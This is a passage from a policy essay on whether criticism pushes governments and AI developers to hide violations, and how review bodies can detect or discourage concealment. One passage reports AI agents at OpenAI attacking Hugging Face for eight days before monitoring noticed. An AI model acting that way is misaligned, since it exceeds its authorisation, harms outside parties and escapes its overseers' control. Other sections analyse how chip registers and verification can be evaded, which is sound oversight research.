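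The disagreement depends mostly on whether a hidden project could keep up with open ones. DeepSeek has trained strong models with a fraction of its American rivals' computing power, which supports Belrose. ChinaTalk's estimates count against her, though they concern large commercial companies operating openly. The figure of 13 to 14 months is also a guess, since no government has imposed a pause and the voluntary ones of 2026 lasted only weeks.

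Belrose's argument is also much weaker against criticism alone. A ban makes further training illegal, so a developer who wants to continue has to hide the work or move it elsewhere. A critical report leaves training legal, so the developer can continue openly, put up with the bad publicity and perhaps change some of its practices.

### How far the human rights comparison holds

Most AI developers lose more from secrecy than secret police do, because they have to show customers and investors what their models can do. Mint describes smaller Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot as unprofitable companies that must keep releasing models to raise money. A richer company could afford to hold a model back for longer, especially if the model speeds up its own research, but it would still give up revenue while its competitors sold their models.

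Public opinion can hurt developers in several ways. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73 percent of Americans believed that technology companies had not done enough to prevent harm to society. After the Democrats won the November midterm elections, the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent in a day, and investors worried about greater scrutiny of data centres. In the switching model, such pressure raises the penalty for visible misconduct, which makes hiding it more attractive. But customers and shareholders may also leave if they learn that a company has hidden misconduct.

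Developers also depend on staff who can resign and find other work. Wang said that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development, and guessed that they were 8 to 10 percent of all employees at frontier developers (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). An AI researcher who speaks out risks losing a job and perhaps being sued, whereas an Argentine officer who exposed a secret prison in 1977 risked his life. Secrets should therefore be harder to keep at AI developers, although searches of private phones make it easier.

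Large data centres are hard to hide because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and local residents and officials usually know where they are. But a data centre's location and power use don't reveal what its computers are doing. Agents at OpenAI were breaking into Hugging Face for eight days before OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert. Neighbours and satellite images could not have revealed what the company's staff couldn't see from inside. Outsiders learned about the attack because it had a victim outside the company. If the agents had stayed on OpenAI's servers, the public would have depended entirely on OpenAI to report it.

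That incident doesn't fit the human rights model in another way, because nobody at OpenAI chose the hidden violation or wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. An internal model can cause harm that outsiders don't see even if the developer doesn't intend to deceive them, and criticism gives the developer reasons both to prevent that harm and to keep it quiet.

People also agree less about what counts as wrong in AI development than they do about torture. AI developers and governments openly dispute whether developers should slow down at all. At a forum in Hong Kong in December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, another senior Chinese expert, wanted mandatory incident reports but said that China and the United States first had to agree on what an AI accident is. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not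 real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who see the American debate about slowing down as a way to contain China. A developer that rejects the critics' standard may defend its conduct openly instead of hiding it.

Courts may settle some of these standards. California's suit accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models without enough oversight, misleading the public about it and breaking the state's unfair competition law, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. A judgment against the company would make careless internal testing more clearly a violation and increase the penalty for it. It would also give developers more reason to hide their tests, unless inspectors or staff were likely to reveal them.

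The comparison with governments is closest in military work. Armed forces can pay for a model that nobody else will use, they are used to secrecy, and they want the technology badly enough to replace a supplier that refuses. A developer under heavy criticism at home could find a defence ministry an attractive customer, because the government that might otherwise investigate it would have an interest in keeping the work going. There is no good evidence yet that a developer has chosen classified work for that reason. If one did, outsiders would probably see only a contract announcement and could not infer the motive from it.

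## How review can be designed to detect or discourage switching

Reviewers can seldom establish why a government or company moved its work out of sight, but they can make the move less worthwhile. In the switching model, they can do this by narrowing the detection gap, adding a penalty for concealment itself, or treating violators more leniently if they come forward.

An extra penalty for concealment works badly on its own. In the worked example, the usual penalty is 5 and outsiders detect only a fifth of hidden abuses, so critics would have to add more than 10 for each hidden abuse they discover to keep the government from switching. If outsiders detected two fifths, adding anything above 2.5 would be enough. Most measures that reviewers have tried therefore aim to improve detection.

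### Counting victims whom nobody reported

Reviewers who track each type of abuse separately will notice some switches, but not a switch to an abuse that never reaches the reports.

Statisticians can estimate the number of unreported victims from the overlap between separate lists. Suppose a church group has the names of 100 victims, a legal aid office has 80, and 20 names are on both lists. The church group found a quarter of the victims on the legal aid office's list. If it also found a quarter of all victims, there are 400 in total, although the two lists together contain only 160 names.

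Peru's truth commission used a more elaborate version in 2003. It had documented about 24,000 deaths and disappearances in the conflict of 1980 to 2000, and estimated the true total at about 69,000. In 2019 the economist Silvio Rendón reanalysed the data and estimated about 48,000. He also attributed more of the deaths to the state than to the Shining Path guerrillas, reversing the commission's finding. The method depends on how the lists are related, and it misses victims whom everyone was afraid to name. It also needs several lists, which may take years to compile, so it is better for auditing the past than for early warning.

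Unidentified bodies can provide evidence of disappearances without relying on witnesses. Reyes, Farbstein and colleagues, in *Harmonizing Legal Approaches to Enforced Disappearances*, report that Mexico had more than 52,000 unidentified bodies in public cemeteries and state institutions by 2021. The country would need 120 years to identify them with its current forensic staff and equipment. Funding forensic laboratories may therefore do as much to expose disappearances as another round of criticism.

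### Unannounced prison visits

The Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture, adopted in 2002, gives access to prisons and police cells to an international subcommittee and to a national body that each member state must set up within a year. Visitors can choose where to go and can interview prisoners in private. People adjust to monitoring they can predict, as they did with pollution monitors and election observers, so visits without notice should reveal more.

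Their reports can also help prisoners in court. Peter Roth, a prisoner in Germany, complained of repeated random strip searches and cited a report by the country's own visiting body that had criticised the practice at his prison. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights awarded him €12,000, according to Heintze (2025) in *(Semi)independent Human Rights Advocates*.

Richard Carver and Lisa Handley's *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016) is the main study of whether such measures reduce torture, covering 16 countries over three decades. They found that less torture was most strongly associated with what police actually did in the first hours of detention, such as telling the family and using only official cells. Independent monitoring was also associated with less torture.

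Heintze cites Carver and Handley's work as evidence that the national visiting bodies help, though less than expected. This claim goes further than their study allows. The Association for the Prevention of Torture explains that they did not set out to evaluate these bodies, and that only two of the countries they studied had a working one for part of the period. Petersen, in *Factor interaction in prevention of torture*, adds that they did not analyse how the various safeguards affect one another. Their torture score also left out lesser ill-treatment. If interrogators had replaced torture with milder abuse, the score would have improved without showing the switch.

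The other weakness is limited coverage. The Convention against Torture has 175 parties but the protocol has only 95, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Twenty-three years later, Colombia ratifies the UN Protocol against torture*. Many members set up their national body years late, and some never have. Heintze expects governments with poor records to restrict these bodies once their reports become embarrassing, and has collected 718 annual reports to test this, but has no results yet. Visits to official prisons can also give abusive officers a reason to use unofficial ones, so safeguards need to include a register of every detainee and a ban on holding anyone elsewhere.

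### Making disappearances costly to deny

The UN convention on enforced disappearance bans secret detention and requires states to keep records of the people they hold. But twenty years after its adoption, only 78 countries have ratified it, and JURIST's *A quiet twilight* (2026) describes its implementation as problematic. There is no good evidence that joining it reduces disappearances, and governments that plan to make people disappear have a reason not to join.

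Human rights courts have tried to narrow the detection gap by changing who must prove what. Normally the accuser has to prove the accusation, but in a disappearance the state controls the arrest logs and may have destroyed them. Weaver's *Who Shall Bear This Burden?* traces the change to a 1982 case against Uruguay, in which the UN Human Rights Committee decided it could accept a well-supported allegation if the government alone had the relevant information and failed to give a satisfactory answer.

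The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has shifted the burden of proof to the state once there was evidence of a pattern of disappearances and of the victim's link to it. The European Court of Human Rights generally requires evidence that state forces detained the person in life-threatening circumstances and that nobody has had reliable news of them since. The government must then explain what happened.

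These rules make it much easier to hold a state responsible, but governments often ignore the judges' orders. One study that Weaver cites examined 70 Inter-American judgments from 1989 to 2006 and found no state that had fully obeyed an order to investigate and prosecute. By 2021 Algeria had complied with none of the UN committee's 44 rulings on disappearances there. Turkey, however, reformed its police custody rules after European judgments, and some observers credit the reforms with protecting detainees better. In the model's terms, the courts have raised the chance of attribution, but the penalty has stayed small.

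Weaver wants disappearances to do more damage to a government's reputation. Once an international body had found a systematic pattern, it would presume the state responsible for every disappearance alleged in that country and period. A public database would list the cases, and the state could clear itself only by investigating each one properly. No court has tried this, and he accepts that the presumption would sometimes be wrong.

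That is unfair, and it also weakens deterrence. A penalty deters only if a government can avoid it by behaving well. If Mexico's government expected blame for everyone a drug cartel abducted, one more abduction by its own soldiers would add little to that blame. The presumption therefore works only if an honest investigation clears the state. Reyes and colleagues welcome a more limited step, a 2023 statement in which the UN's disappearances committee showed it was willing to shift the burden where states tolerate abductions by criminal groups.

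Legal definitions can also exclude short disappearances. In Venezuela, security forces made people disappear for about five days on average, sometimes to hide evidence of torture, according to Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights' *Human Rights Law Must Recognize Short-Term Enforced Disappearances*. Two UN bodies now hold that "no time is too short" for an enforced disappearance. But the statute of the International Criminal Court requires an intention to remove the victim from the law's protection for a "prolonged period", so prosecutors there might be unable to charge the officers with enforced disappearance.

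If reviewers count brief disappearances, a government can't improve its record merely by shortening them. But a count that treats a five-day disappearance the same as a thirty-year one will hide real changes in how much people suffer. Reviewers can avoid this by publishing how long each disappearance lasted. They should also separate deliberate secrecy from administrative failure, since some Venezuelan cases arose because officials couldn't process detainees in time.

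### When publicity does harm

All these measures produce information, and reviewers then have to decide who should see it. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that publicity sometimes makes violations more common, because neighbouring governments that learn of a secret nuclear programme may conclude that the treaty isn't working and start programmes of their own. Carnegie and Carson use American records to argue that the US government sometimes kept quiet about other countries' violations for this reason.

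Carnegie and Carson's 2019 article, *The Disclosure Dilemma*, concerns a different obstacle. A government may learn of a violation from a spy or an intercepted call and say nothing because an accusation would expose the source. It can avoid this by giving the information to an international body that can protect it. Carnegie and Carson found that after the IAEA improved its ability to protect intelligence, governments shared more with it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The agency also gained new inspection methods in the 1990s, and the Cold War had just ended, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to confidentiality.

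Confidential disclosure gives influence to the countries with the best spies, and those countries can be wrong. In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. That March, the agency's director told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. The agency, an independent body, had tested the secret evidence as it should, but the public could judge the accusation only because the director announced the result.

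Their argument about publicity applies less well to torture, since governments don't usually torture people because a neighbour does. Publicity is also the main penalty most human rights groups can impose, and without it a government may have nothing to fear from being found out. The argument fits AI better, since news of a rival's secret training project could well lead other countries to speed up their own.

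Under the torture protocol, the subcommittee sends its report to the government in confidence and publishes it if the government agrees. If the government refuses to cooperate, the UN's Committee against Torture can publish the report anyway. A similar rule would suit California's confidential summaries of internal AI risks, letting the state publish a company's summary if the company ignored the problems it describes.

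### Reports and whistleblowers at AI companies

Developers would gain less from keeping a model in-house if extensive internal use carried the same testing and publication duties as a release. But these duties would add paperwork and the risk that rivals or thieves learn about unreleased systems. It is too early to tell whether California's new reporting law changes what companies do.

Competition law has a longer record of leniency for those who confess. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has spared the first company to confess to a price-fixing cartel. Nathan Miller (2009) estimated that this policy made the department 62 percent more likely to detect a cartel and reduced the formation of new ones by 59 percent, though it also lets some guilty firms escape punishment. AI regulators could similarly reduce fines for developers that promptly report their own incidents. The effect would probably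 be weaker because an AI company hiding an incident has no partner who might confess first, as a cartel member does.

Employees can help expose hidden violations. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed 17 percent of them, compared with 7 percent for the securities regulator. In health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent. But most of the employees who gave their names said they had lost their jobs or had their duties changed.

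California's AI law protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It shifts the burden of proof much as the human rights courts do. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

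The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators. The dispute over Tomek Korbak's contacts with METR shows why this matters. Extending the protection to approved evaluators would make it safer for staff to answer their questions. Companies would reasonably want limits on disclosing model designs, and they might respond to the change by telling fewer employees about sensitive work.

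### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with an employee's access could see internal models, incident logs and staff discussions, which those who only test the finished product cannot. OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors were a step toward this, though Mowshowitz thinks they fell short of it.

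American nuclear regulation provides a precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every operating power plant and normally moves them after seven years to keep them from growing too close to the staff. These inspectors are public officials, whereas AI evaluators work under agreements with the companies they examine.

A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) shows how much the rules for choosing, paying and checking auditors matter. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. Auditors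 became 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

Evaluating an AI model is harder than measuring pollution, because people disagree about how to measure the model's risks. But the lesson about incentives should still apply. Evaluators would be more credible if companies could not choose them, end their access after a bad report, or stop them from telling a regulator what they found. The drawback is that more people would have access to some of the world's most valuable software.

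### Accounting for chips and data centres

Evaluators can examine only the projects they know about. To find others, they could use the kind of chip tracking that PauseAI proposes, with a register that records each chip's path from the factory to its owner. A few factories make nearly all the most advanced AI chips, which would make tracking easier.

Chips could also help confirm where they are. A trusted server sends a coded question, the chip signs the answer, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. That is accurate enough to confirm the country in some cases, but it does not show what the chip is doing.

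Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would compare the snapshots from a random sample of chips with the developer's training records, and rerun short stretches of the training to see whether the results match. If a banned project used 10 percent of the registered chips, a check of 30 chips would miss it about 4 percent of the time. If it used 1 percent, inspectors would need to check about 300 chips for similar confidence. These figures assume that every check works and that the register is complete.

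Much of this equipment does not exist yet. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) conclude that states could eventually use six largely independent methods to check projects with thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and three on people, including whistleblowers. But they warn that many of the technologies still need to be built or tested against serious attempts to defeat them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart (2025) agree that many of the ideal tools aren't feasible yet, and argue that physical inspections can often take their place.

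Reviewers can be fairly confident of finding a very large data centre, but much less confident of finding smaller sites or chips sold before any register began. They can also be much less confident of learning what a large data centre is used for unless they get inside. Better algorithms would add to the uncertainty, because a project that needed thousands of chips one year might need far fewer a few years later. The main drawback of closer monitoring is that the equipment could also expose trade secrets or help a government spy on lawful users.

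### Which measures reach military programmes?

Most of these measures do not extend to military activity. California's law excludes lawful federal activity, the EU's rules exclude purely military systems, and an evaluator's agreement with a company gives no right to enter a classified network. Even the torture protocol, which has no military exemption, depends on officials letting inspectors in. In May 2016 the UN subcommittee suspended a visit to Ukraine after officials denied it access to places where it suspected the security service was holding people. It returned that September and completed the visit, so the suspension may have had some effect.

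Inspectors with security clearances could examine classified AI work without publishing what they saw. The Pentagon has an inspector general, who can investigate secret programmes and report to Congress. But such officials depend on the government they examine. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. Foreign governments would also have little reason to trust their findings.

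Chip accounting and satellite images have the widest reach, since military data centres need the same chips and electricity as commercial ones and satellites can photograph them without anyone's permission. These methods can show that an armed force has the means to train a frontier model, but not whether it is training one or what the model is for. Insiders can disclose such details, as Vladimir Pasechnik did for Soviet germ weapons, but he had to defect to do it, and no whistleblower law will protect someone who tells a foreign inspector about a secret weapon.

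Governments have sometimes let foreigners inspect military sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though the host may cover up unrelated secrets. No government used this right in the convention's first 25 years. The New START treaty gave the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections a year at each other's nuclear bases, and both used them for most of a decade because each wanted to count the other's warheads. The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine.
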